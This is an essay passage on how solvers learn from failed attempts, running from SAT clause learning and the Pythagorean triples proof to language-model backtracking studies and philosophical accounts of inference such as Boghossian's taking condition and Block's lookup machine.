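Simon's safe shows that how much a failed try rules out depends on the problem. Without clicks, a burglar who crosses off failures needs an average of fifty billion billion tries, and one who forgets them needs twice as many. With clicks, about 500 tries are enough, because each failure rules out so much. If the first dial doesn't click at 37, for example, the burglar can rule out all billion billion combinations with 37 on that dial. Even a burglar who forgot which settings had failed, but left each dial alone once it clicked, would need only about a thousand tries.

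Without the clicks, a wrong combination gives no information about any other combination, so even the most skilled burglar can only cross it off. A judge therefore has to check whether a solver's failures contained anything to learn before faulting it for learning nothing from them.

Programmers can sometimes design a search so that it shows which parts of a failed candidate are correct. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to write code for new kinds of language model. If a model has a probability *p* of writing a valid program in one go, and starts again after every failure, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The system instead writes the program in parts, checks each part and keeps the ones that pass. If a program has ten parts and the model gets each one right half the time, rewriting the whole program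 after every failure takes 1,024 attempts on average, while rewriting only the failed part takes 20 much shorter ones.

On 100 test proposals, the full system produced valid code 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when it did not work part by part. Working part by part nearly doubled the average cost, partly because the programs were more than twice as long. The method also benefits more from keeping what worked than from working out why other attempts failed.

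### Duncker's tumour

Most problems give no signal when part of an answer is right, but a failed proposal can still show what a better one has to do. The classic example is Karl Duncker's problem of destroying a stomach tumour with rays while sparing the healthy tissue on the way. *On Problem-Solving*, first published in German in 1935, sets out the attempts of one person who worked on this aloud for about half an hour.

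| Proposal | What is wrong with it | What a solution must do |
|---|---|---|
| Send the rays down the oesophagus | It is not a clear, straight path | Spare the tissue that the rays do pass through |
| Swallow something that blocks the rays, to shield the stomach wall | Other healthy tissue is also in the way | Spare everything between the skin and the tumour |
| Turn the rays up to full strength once they arrive | Rays are not like a needle that can be inserted first and used later | Have the rays weak on the way and strong at the tumour, at the same time |

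The last requirement nearly describes the answer. The person proposed sending a broad, weak beam through a lens that focuses it on the tumour. Ordinary lenses don't bend these rays, so a better version uses several weak beams from different directions. If ten beams each have a tenth of the necessary strength, only the place where they all cross gets the full dose.

Duncker arranged the proposals in a tree. The goal is at the top, and below it are three general ideas: keep the rays away from healthy tissue, make that tissue less sensitive, or weaken the rays on their way. Each concrete proposal falls under one of these. Sending the rays down the oesophagus or through a tube in the body wall, for instance, would keep them away from healthy tissue. When a proposal fails, the solver can look for another way to carry out the same general idea, or move up the tree and try a different one. A solver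 who rejects the swallowed shield for the right reason also rules out every other plan that protects only the stomach wall. A failure that makes sense in this way resembles what Köhler called a good error.

The tree makes the process look tidier than it was. It groups the proposals by idea, but the solver jumped between ideas and returned to the hopeless plan of moving the tumour after dropping it. Duncker's experimenter also helped. He pointed out that the stomach wall wasn't the only tissue at risk, stressed that the rays destroy tissue only at sufficient intensity, and shortly before the solution asked how one could reduce the intensity on the way to the tumour. Some of the learning from failure therefore came from the experimenter, and a judge who saw only the list of proposals would give the solver too much credit.

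### Popper on refutation

Karl Popper thought that scientists learn by finding out that their theories are wrong. A single black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he describes a cycle in which scientists propose a tentative theory to solve a problem, eliminate its errors through tests, and are left with a new problem. The new problem is harder because the next theory has to match the successes of the refuted one and also pass the test that it failed.

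For example, the point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A successor theory had to account for this extra shift and still agree with Newton's theory almost everywhere else. Einstein's general theory of relativity did so in 1915.

But a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption to blame, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out before Popper wrote. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were no further planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury and spent decades looking for a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Each failed prediction showed only that Newton's theory and the assumptions about the solar system could not all be true.

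A more common objection is that Popper leaves the source of conjectures unexplained. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he says that how a new idea occurs to someone is a matter for psychology, not for the logic of science. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson objected that scientists have reasons for proposing one hypothesis rather than another, well before they test it. The number of possible theories supports his objection. Infinitely many theories agree with any finite set of observations, so a scientist who only crossed them off would never get closer to the truth. Eliminating Newton's theory because of the 43 seconds, for example, did not produce Einstein's.

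Herbert Simon argued in *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973) that one procedure for finding patterns in data can be better than another, just as the Logic Theorist was better than the British Museum algorithm, and that we can study what makes it better. Popper never set out to explain invention, so his account deals mainly with the test and very little with the generator. If we know only that a scientist gave up refuted theories promptly, we don't know whether the next theory was a deduction, an informed hunch or a lucky guess.

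### Learning a rule from a dead end

Some computer programs that solve satisfiability (SAT) problems can work out which of their choices caused a failure. A SAT problem is to make each of many variables true or false so that every condition in a list, called a *clause*, holds. *The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) illustrates the method with a small puzzle, which is to colour each number from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no sum *a* + *b* = *c* with three different numbers is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 8, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 in red and the rest in blue, but none of the 2⁹, or 512, colourings of 1 to 9 works.

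A plain backtracking program colours the numbers in order. Whenever a sum comes out in a single colour, the program undoes its latest choice and tries the other colour, and if both colours fail, it goes back one number further. On this puzzle it hits 54 dead ends before ruling out every colouring. In seven of them, 1 and 3 are both blue, but the program treats these as seven separate mistakes.

A program that uses *conflict-driven clause learning* follows up the consequences of each choice. Suppose it makes 1 and 3 blue.

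- 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4, so 2 and 4 must be red.
- 2 + 4 = 6, so 6 must be blue.
- 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9, so 7 and 9 must be red.
- But 2 + 7 = 9, and now all three are red.

The program then traces the contradiction back to the choices that caused it. There were only two, so it adds a clause to its list requiring at least one of 1 and 3 to be red. That single failure excludes 128 of the 512 colourings, nearly all of which the program has never looked at.

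If 1 stays blue, the new clause makes 3 red. If 5 is blue, then 4 and 6 are red, so 2 and 7 are blue, and 2 + 5 = 7 is all blue. If 5 is red, then 2 and 8 are blue, so 6 and 9 are red, and 3 + 6 = 9 is all red. So 1 can't be blue. The same argument with the colours swapped shows that 1 can't be red either, which makes six failures in all. Learning accounts for only part of the drop from 54 failures to six, because the program also coloured the most informative numbers first and worked out what each choice forced.

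Learning helps much more when the program has made many choices that are irrelevant to the failure. Suppose these nine numbers were part of a larger problem, and the program had first made twenty unrelated yes-or-no choices. Plain backtracking would repeat the whole search through the nine numbers for each combination of those choices, 1,048,576 times in all. A learned clause contains only the choices that the failure depended on, so it still applies when the others change.

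In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), Marijn Heule, who builds these programs, says they are very good at working out, after a mistake, "what did it depend on?" Duhem's difficulty can be solved here because the program has a complete list of its assumptions and can check which ones it used. Astronomers had no such list, and nobody had written down "there is no eighth planet" as something to doubt.

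Each failure changes what the program tries next, so the method isn't brute force in the sense that fits Ana, although Heule and Kullmann call it brute force, with "brute reasoning" added. Every learned clause also follows logically from the earlier ones, unlike a heuristic such as moving the smallest disk to the middle peg.

### When the failures are the proof

A solver can prove that the numbers from 1 to 8 can be coloured by showing a colouring. The failed attempts don't affect whether that colouring is right, so the solver can discard them. To prove that 1 to 9 can't be coloured, the solver needs the failures as evidence, and they must cover every case. A search that skips half the candidates may still find a valid colouring, but a claim of impossibility may be false if the search skipped even one case.

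*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) is an example of both on a vast scale. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers where *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains such a triple. Heule and colleagues proved that this can be done for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825, and therefore not for all positive whole numbers.

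A computer can check whether a division of the first 7,824 numbers is valid in a second and, according to *The Science of Brute Force*, find a valid one in about a minute. The proof that no valid division exists for the first 7,825 took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and the record of failed attempts fills almost 200 terabytes.

*How Hard Really Is SAT* (2016) points out that simple brute force is impractical, because there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to divide the numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues first made the problem smaller. A number that belongs to only one triple can always be placed last, on whichever side breaks up that triple, so the triple can be ignored. Removing such triples repeatedly left 3,745 numbers to place. They then split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the places of 12 to 49 numbers, and split those into billions of smaller cases. A clause-learning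 program refuted them all, reusing what it had learned from one small case in the next. This took about two days on 800 processors.

The program had human help. Its standard rule for choosing which numbers to split on would have needed an estimated 300,000 hours, but Heule adjusted the rule by hand for this problem, which brought the time down to 35,000.

The proof consists of the failed cases, so someone had to check them. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), by Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp, reports a check by a formally verified program. It took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases cover every possibility, and 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that each case fails. Readers must still trust the translation of the original question into clauses, which Heule and colleagues did with a program of only 19 lines.

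It is less clear whether the proof explains anything. Heule told Quanta Magazine that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called it "the most disgusting proof ever". Heule and colleagues had described such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. Heule argues that mathematicians overvalue understanding and undervalue trust, since nobody understands all of mathematics and people constantly build on results that others have checked. But in *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, he says that a shorter proof would have been preferable.

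This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that the theorem is true, but Gowers may have wanted an explanation of why it is true. The mutilated chessboard shows the difference. A computer can prove by exhaustion that 31 dominoes won't cover it, but counting the colours also shows why, and works just as well for a 100-by-100 board. The 200-terabyte proof applies to 7,825 and gives little idea of what would happen if the numbers were divided into three parts instead of two. Three parts are enough for the numbers up to at least ten million, and *The Science of Brute Force* suggests that we may never learn whether there is a limit.

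The search did yield a partial explanation. Once we fix the side of one number, 2,304 others turn out to be on the same side in every successful division of the first 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always together, and 625 and 7,800 are always together on the other side. Now

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so 7,825 can't go on either side. This is a real reason, and short enough to check with a pocket calculator. But it explains only the last step, because the only known reason why those four numbers are stuck where they are is that everything else failed. *How Hard Really Is SAT* looked at all seven triples that contain 7,825 and found nothing that marks the number out. It suggests thinking of it as a tipping point.

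Heule and Kullmann argue that some short mathematical statements may have only enormous proofs. They call these statements "alien" truths and argue that ignoring them would leave random holes in our knowledge. It is hard to tell which statements are alien, since someone may still find a short proof. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns how evenly a sequence of +1s and −1s can be spread out, SAT solvers first settled a special case by a huge search. Terence Tao then proved the general result by ordinary mathematics, but the exact figure for the special case still depends on the search.

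Proofs by exhaustion also differ in how they use failures. To show that a Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 starting digits to have a unique solution, Gary McGuire and colleagues checked 5,472,730,538 cases by computer. The result of one case did not help eliminate the next. The Pythagorean proof, by contrast, could be completed only by generalising from failures.

### Do language models use their failures?

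People rarely publish their dead ends, so a language model trained on polished solutions sees few examples of anyone noticing a mistake and going back. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such examples help. Its main task is a kind of maze in which the model sees only the moves open from its current position and must reach the goal without entering a forbidden spot. A legal move may turn out several steps later to lead nowhere.

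They trained some copies of a small model only on correct paths. For the others, they also let the model explore, used a program to check its moves, and turned each failed branch into a training example showing where to backtrack. They then repeated the experiment on small Sudoku puzzles and on Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to restack blocks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

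| Task | Trained on correct solutions only | Trained on failed branches too |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden maze | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65 | 82 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, hardest only | 48 | 66 |
| Blocksworld | 29.4 | 50.4 |

The maze result is striking, but it overstates the method's benefit. No one can avoid wrong turns in a maze they can't see, and the models in the first column were trained only on correct paths, with no examples of turning back. Exploration also gave the other models more training examples of every kind, including successes. The gains on Sudoku and Blocksworld are probably a better guide to how much the method helps.

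A model can also go back without learning from the failure. In the maze, 47.7 per cent of the better-trained model's returns were to exactly the choice that had caused the trouble, against 23.2 per cent for the model that had seen only correct paths. But in the simplest version of the system, the software deletes the failed branch from the text when the model goes back, so the model can make the same mistake again. Beresnev and colleagues therefore had the software insert a short note about what the model had tried and why that had failed. With these notes, the models solved noticeably more of the mixed Sudoku puzzles. Tripling the training on failed branches made the models better at choosing where to return to, but usually reduced the number of puzzles they solved. A note still does less than a learned clause, because it describes one abandoned branch and does not state a rule for the rest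 of the search.

Larger models can lose track of failures that are still in their context. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave fourteen models programming problems and asked for the output, which required them to carry out long procedures step by step. It graded difficulty by how many lines of code a computer would execute. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 84.2 per cent right at the easiest level, 48.3 per cent at the middle one and 27.8 per cent at the hardest, where a full solution would take an estimated million tokens, or pieces of text. With a higher reasoning setting, it got 33.6 per cent at the hardest level.

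One problem asks for the path of a word through a grid of letters. It requires no arithmetic, only trying a path and backing up when it fails. QwQ, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did steadily worse as the words got longer and struggled to finish at around twenty letters. Its written reasoning shows why. It checked the same few sequences of squares over and over and did not move on to new ones. This is the forgetful solver from the start of the section, with the difference that the list of failures was there to read. (A network might also backtrack internally without writing it down, but that evidently didn't help here.)

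Ding and colleagues then had GPT-5 read QwQ's reasoning on the wrong answers from the whole benchmark. It found backtracking failures in 89.2 per cent of them and lost or misread earlier information in 71.1 per cent. The first figure is less informative than it looks because the definition of a backtracking failure includes any failure to explore the alternatives adequately, which fits almost every unsuccessful search. There is also no matching figure for the answers QwQ got right.

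The scores also need careful interpretation. The researchers removed any problem for which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved all five hard examples, which lowers those two models' results by design. Seven computer science students who tried twenty of the easiest questions got 75 per cent right, so the tasks are laborious for people too. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 keep track of what they have tried.

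A system can also use its failures to change the generator. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) paired a small model that suggests changes to a program with a much larger one that writes the code. A checker scores each result. During the search, the system trains the small model further on those scores, making suggestions like the successful ones more likely and suggestions like the poor ones less likely.

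One task was to write a program that packs irregular shapes as tightly as possible. With this training, the best program scored 91.89 out of 100, compared with 89.10 for the best human entry and 84.85 when the researchers kept the small model fixed. The fixed version also stored scored attempts and built on the promising ones, so retraining accounts for the seven-point gap. On a second task, speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip, retraining cut the running time by only about 2.5 per cent.

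This kind of learning lies somewhere between Cleo's and that of Thorndike's cats. The system generalises, since a low score makes a whole family of suggestions less likely, including many it never tried. But the score doesn't identify what was wrong with an attempt, and a good suggestion can score badly because the larger model implemented it badly. Retraining can therefore turn the small model away from an idea that would have worked, unlike a learned clause, which excludes only what is impossible.

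## Judging whether the steps were taken for reasons

Locke's standard for reasoning was that the reasoner sees how each step supports the next. A solver can learn from its failures and still fall short of this. The shortfall is easiest to see in a program that learns nothing, such as the one that prints every string of symbols in order until a proof checker accepts one. Suppose that the accepted proof contains these lines:

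1. Rain fell overnight.
2. If rain fell overnight, the streets are wet.
3. So the streets are wet.

The third line follows from the first two, but the program printed it only because its symbols came next in the order. The program also prints a version that ends with dry streets, along with vast amounts of gibberish. It would go through the same strings whatever theorem it was looking for, and the theorem would affect only where it stopped.

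The checker does respond to how the lines are related, because it compares each one with a short list of permitted patterns. People may disagree over whether that is reasoning, but we can still judge the generator. A clerk could do the machine's work by copying out the same strings in the same order and comparing them with a rule sheet. The clerk has beliefs and can reason, but would write each line because it came next in the order, not because an earlier line supported it. The problem is therefore how the lines were produced, and it would remain even if machines could think.

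### The taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what makes a series of thoughts an inference. It isn't enough for one thought to come after another, or even to be caused by it. Suppose that whenever a gloomy man thinks he is having fun, this causes him to think there is a lot of suffering in the world. He hasn't inferred the suffering from the fun, because he doesn't regard his having fun as evidence that others suffer.

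Boghossian's answer is the *taking condition*, under which a thinker infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. The thinker may be wrong about the support, so the condition allows for bad reasoning. It also makes reasoning something a person does to work out what follows from their beliefs.

The condition would explain how deductive and inductive reasoning differ in the reasoner's mind. A mathematician takes the premises to guarantee the conclusion, while a scientist may take them only to make it likely. Showing that the premises could be true and the conclusion false should therefore worry the mathematician, but it need not worry the scientist.

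It would also explain why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Boghossian, an ordinary person can't infer it directly from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of whole-number arithmetic, because they can't see that the axioms support it without a proof like Andrew Wiles's. He makes an exception for people like Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found many facts about numbers obvious. So a judge can't use the size of a leap alone to tell whether it was an inference, because the same leap might be an inference for Ramanujan and a guess for almost anyone else.

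### Carroll's tortoise

It is hard to say what taking is. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, showed in 1895 what goes wrong if we treat it as another premise. Achilles has a notebook with two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

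The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, Achilles writes it down, and the Tortoise asks why he should accept Z given A, B and C. So Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still adding steps, and the Tortoise thinks there are now a thousand and one.

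Adding more premises can't help, because a person must still infer the conclusion from them. The proof checker, for example, accepts the line about wet streets because its code applies a rule to the two lines before it. If we deleted that code and added the rule to the proof as another line, the checker would have no way to apply it.

So taking can't be a belief that serves as an extra premise. It might be a background belief, but then we need to know what makes one belief a premise and another background, which is part of what a theory of inference should explain. Such a belief also seems too sophisticated for a child who sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and works out that the friend must be hiding somewhere else.

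Boghossian then considers the idea that to infer is to follow a rule, which threatens a regress. Someone whose rule is to answer every email immediately seems to reason that an email has arrived, that the rule requires them to answer it, and that they should therefore answer. If following a rule requires an inference, and every inference requires following a rule, nobody could ever start doing either. In 2012 he concluded that rule-following must be a basic notion that we can't analyse any further.

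Boghossian was more hopeful six years later. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) proposes that the thinker has the impression that the conclusion follows, without inferring that it does. The impression can guide the thinker directly, much as a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to her left guides her during a rally, without her deducing each time what the intention requires.

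In quick, everyday inferences, people aren't aware of taking their premises to support their conclusions, so Boghossian holds that the taking is *tacit*. Similarly, we learn to use a phone by following instructions, come to use it without thinking, and go back to the instructions when it doesn't respond. From outside, tacit taking looks just like habit until something goes wrong. A judge can then look at whether the solver is able to find the step and examine it, as a solver who tacitly took the premises to support the conclusion should be.

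### Weakening the condition

Other philosophers think the condition demands too much. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's first paper, concluded that we should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Without it, they need another way to distinguish inference from thoughts that merely cause each other. Shea describes what such thoughts lack as some kind of appreciation that the conclusion follows from what came before.

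Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, proposes that following a rule involves a disposition both to do something and to have it *seem right* as an application of the rule. In his sense, it seems right only if the person would change their mind if it failed a check. Someone who says that nine sixes are 54, for example, might check by taking 6 from 60, and would give up the answer if the result were different. By contrast, someone who picks 125 as a random number has nothing to check.

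This readiness doesn't require a belief about support, so the Tortoise has no extra premise to ask Achilles to write down. Broome thinks that a person who reaches a belief this way already takes the premises to support it, at least implicitly. He admits that processes outside the person's control determine what seems right. But signing a letter is still something we do, even though such processes move our fingers.

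McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, keep less of Boghossian's idea. They distinguish *taking* the premises to support the conclusion, which means representing them that way, from *treating* them as if they did. Someone who walks across a frozen pond treats the ice as strong enough, even if they never think about its strength. McHugh and Way argue that inference needs only the treating. They answer the Fermat example by asking why nobody can directly take the axioms to support the theorem. The reason may be a limit to how irrational people can be, which could also explain, without appealing to taking, why nobody can make the inference.

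McHugh and Way, in *What is Reasoning?*, also argue that Broome's account lets in too much. Someone could follow the rule of believing that they hear trumpets whenever they believe that it is raining and that rain will melt the snow, while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. This fits Broome's definition, but it would be strange to call it reasoning. McHugh and Way think the missing element is the aim of getting things right, which for beliefs means getting the truth. People show this aim when they stop using a rule because they see that it leads from truth to falsehood, and when they drop a premise because a good rule has led to an absurd conclusion.

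Hlobil (2018), in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, doubts that an aim can explain what the taking condition explains. It would be absurd to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while thinking that the horoscope is no evidence of it. The taking condition explains the absurdity, because you would be taking the horoscope as support while denying that it is any. McHugh and Way instead say that you would be knowingly using an unreliable means to your end. But they explain having an end in terms of dispositions that adjust towards the truth, and Hlobil points out that eyesight has those too, since people who wear inverting glasses for several days come to see the world the right way up again. Yet there is nothing absurd about seeing one line as longer than another in an optical illusion while knowing that they are equal.

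Hlobil's objection shows that McHugh and Way's theory is missing something, but not that the missing part is taking. A judge can make progress without knowing which account is right, because on all three, solvers who took a step for a reason should be unable to carry on as before once they see that the reason is bad.

### A program, a guesser and a checker

Eve and Femi try to find two numbers that add up to 100 and differ by 36. The numbers 32 and 68 pop into Eve's head, and she believes they are right. They pop into Femi's head too, but she believes they are right only after checking their sum and difference.

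| Account of reasoning | The program that prints strings | Eve | Femi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian: taking something to support the answer | No | No | Yes, when she checks |
| Broome: following a rule and being open to correction | Not the generator; perhaps the checker | No | Yes, when she checks |
| McHugh and Way: following rules with the aim of getting the truth | No | Unclear | Yes, when she checks |

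Eve is the hardest to classify. On Boghossian's account, she would have been reasoning if she had thought that the answer must be 68 because 68, 100 and 36 are all even. That would have been terrible reasoning, and would have given her the same numbers. McHugh and Way discuss the rule of believing whatever occurs to you, which fits her exactly. They say a person could follow it without reasoning, for instance as a joke. But suppose Eve isn't joking, wants the truth and trusts her hunches. She then has the right aim, and their account doesn't make clear whether she is reasoning badly or not at all. Boghossian can ask whether she takes the hunch itself as evidence. If she does, she has inferred the answer from her record as a guesser, not from anything in the puzzle.

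Femi had good reasons to accept the pair but none to propose it, so the two steps need separate verdicts. Formal Philosophy's *What reasoning is* (2026), an online tutorial, makes a similar distinction with a child who is asked for 1 + 1 and says 4, then 3, then 2. The child has found the answer but hasn't justified it. A child who checked every number on a finite list and showed that only 2 works would have a proof by exhaustion. Femi falls between these cases because she knows that her pair works, but her search, unlike Ben's derivation, doesn't rule out other pairs.

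Like Femi, the program and its checker combine a blind generator with a sound test. Boghossian would still reject the comparison, because he is interested in inferences for which we can hold the reasoner responsible, and when a machine goes wrong we blame its designers or users. This criterion excludes both the program that prints every string and one that derives the theorem in six steps, so it can't help us tell them apart.

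His other complaint is more relevant. He holds that reasoning works on the contents of thoughts and not on symbols, and the checker would treat the three lines the same way if they were about nothing. Broome's account makes it easier for a machine to count as reasoning, because seeming right is a matter of dispositions and doesn't require a feeling. A checker that reran its own steps and withdrew any verdict that failed would come fairly close to meeting Broome's standard.

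### Waiting for thoughts

Femi didn't choose to think of 32 and 68, and perhaps people never choose their thoughts. Galen Strawson's *Mental ballistics* (2003) argues that much less of our thinking is action than we suppose. Seli's *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (2017) explains that Strawson counts only acts of will and "catalysis", which is preparing the mind to receive thoughts, as mental action. On this view, we can turn to a problem, concentrate, and bring our attention back when it wanders, but then we have to wait, because we can't intentionally control which judgements and ideas come to us. Wu's *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity* quotes a passage in which Strawson describes reaching a decision as a "distinctively rational reflex".

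The word "rational" marks an important difference between this picture of a human thinker and someone who switches on the string-printing program and waits. When it strikes Ben that he could add the sum to the difference, he may have done nothing to bring the thought about, yet it may have come to him because of what the puzzle says. The program's next string would have come next whatever the puzzle said. Strawson's argument threatens Boghossian's claim that we are active all the way from premises to conclusion, but not the idea that people believe things for reasons, because a reason can bring about a belief without anyone directing the process. Critics such as Andrei Buckareff, whom PhilPapers includes in its survey of the debate, also think Strawson's notion of mental action is too narrow.

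Mark Richard, whose view Boghossian discusses, thinks that much adult inference involves this kind of waiting. For example, a light won't go on, and the thought comes to you that you probably pulled the wire out when you changed the bulb. You didn't observe the process that produced the thought, but you can accept, reject or check it, so others can hold you responsible if you keep it. Boghossian replies that deciding whether to keep it takes explicit reasoning, so not all reasoning can consist of thoughts coming to mind. This is a fair point about the check, but Richard could say that the verdict of the check comes to mind in the same way. Sooner or later a person just sees that a step is good, which the Tortoise refused to do.

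In his late essays, Gilbert Ryle asked what Rodin's statue *The Thinker* is doing, and answered that the man is trying things out. He says things to himself tentatively to see whether they lead anywhere, like someone looking for a way across country where there is no path yet. For Ryle, thinking consists in the experimental way the person says these things, not in a second, hidden activity behind the words. On this view, even the most careful thinking involves trial.

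Ryle also adapted Carroll's regress to argue that knowing how to reason is a skill, not knowledge of some further truth. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule intelligently would require consulting another, and so on. He contrasted skills with habits, which produce the same performance each time. A skilled person learns from each performance and adjusts the next.

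A recent defence of Ryle combines this contrast with Dennett's tower of creatures that learn by trial. Ryle seems to have thought that know-how needs *self-regulation*, or trying something and adjusting to the result. As a requirement about the past, this seems too strong, because someone who woke up with a concert pianist's abilities would know how to play without ever having practised. It is more plausible as a requirement about the future. An animal might live on yellow berries and keep eating them after they become poisonous, although they make it sick every time. That animal never knew how to feed itself, even when the berries were safe, because it couldn't have responded to a change.

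The string-printing program fails this requirement because it would print strings in the same order even if the checker had rejected a million of them for the same mistake. But Thorndike's cats meet the requirement, so meeting it doesn't show that a solver is inferring. The requirement separates skill from fixed routine, and a solver can show skill in trial and error as well as in reasoning.

### Block's lookup machine

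In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that behaviour alone can't show intelligence. He imagines a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour that a judge could have with it. The judge types a remark, and the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine only looks up ready-made answers and doesn't adjust to anything, but it would pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they decided which conversations were sensible.

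Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing behind it. His conclusion doesn't require a machine to think as people do. Many kinds of processing may count as intelligent, and he needs only the claim that looking up every reply in a list isn't one of them.

The obvious objection is that the list would be far too long. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues that it could not fit in our universe. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, so a judge could fill 400 characters, or about seventy words, in about 2⁴⁰⁰ plausible ways. That is roughly 10¹²⁰, which is also one estimate of how many bits the visible universe could store. An hour of conversation would need far more.

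Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that a lookup table able to pass the Turing test would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a person can keep talking with the same brain. He thinks the interesting question is whether a program of reasonable size could pass, and that the table's inefficiency may be a good reason not to credit it with understanding.

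These replies don't refute Block, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. One imaginary exception is enough to refute that definition, even if nobody could build it. Shieber claims instead that in a universe as small as ours, a long and sensible conversation is excellent evidence that no such table produced it.

The replies are still very useful, because a judge of real solvers needs evidence more than definitions. But they apply only when the number of possible questions is enormous. There are about 250 billion puzzles of Ben's kind with sums of up to a million, and a table of the answers would fit on a one-terabyte disk, so a solver could pass every test with numbers of that size by looking them up. With sums of up to fifty digits, there are more puzzles than atoms in the visible universe, so no table could hold them. Trying pairs in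 order, as Ana does, would also take far too long. A solver who quickly gets such puzzles right must be using something like Ben's method, even if somebody else discovered it.

Block treated intelligence and consciousness as separate questions. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, and his lookup machine lacks it because of how it processes information. Consciousness, meaning what it is like to have an experience, may depend on more than how a system processes information. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), he had imagined the people of China connected by radio so that together they did the same processing as a single brain, and he doubted that the system would feel anything. If he is right, we cannot infer whether a solver has experiences from evidence that it took its steps for reasons.

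### The abductive appearance of language models

Language models can hold a conversation without storing every possible one, but some philosophers still deny that they reason. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that these models are *stochastic*, or governed by probabilities, at their core, and that only their output looks like *abduction*, which is inference from evidence to a possible explanation. Someone who sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained is using abduction. Inference to the best explanation also compares possible explanations. If a laptop is missing, the lock is broken and there are footprints by the window, a friend may have borrowed the laptop, but a burglary would also explain the lock and the footprints.

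A model asked why a car might not start on a cold morning may suggest a weak battery or thick oil, then name the battery as the most likely cause. A mechanic might say the same. Floridi and colleagues hold that the model is only producing sentences that are probable in writing about cars, including the one that picks the battery. They add that a model can't check its explanations against the world unless someone connects it to other tools, and that it tends to offer an explanation when the right answer would be "I don't know". On this account, the model generates candidate explanations that someone or something else has to test.

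An output that sounds like an explanation is weak evidence of inference. People's writing is full of "because" and "therefore", so a system trained on it would use those words whether or not it had inferred anything, just as a person could put "therefore" in front of a guess.

But the way a model picks its next word tells us little about how it calculated the probabilities. The program that runs the model can always choose the most probable word, which removes chance from the choice without changing how the probabilities are calculated. Floridi and colleagues say that the process would still be stochastic in effect, because training finds its statistical patterns from a random starting point. But chance also played a part in Ben's education, and that doesn't settle whether he is reasoning now.

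Floridi and colleagues concede that whether a process is random can depend on how we describe it. If Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss comes up heads, his clothes look random to a stranger but not to anyone who has seen the coin. A model could likewise be stochastic under one description and compare explanations under another. Block's argument strengthens this reply. If the kind of processing matters, knowing that a system predicts the next word isn't enough, since it might do so by recalling a stock phrase or by working out the problem.

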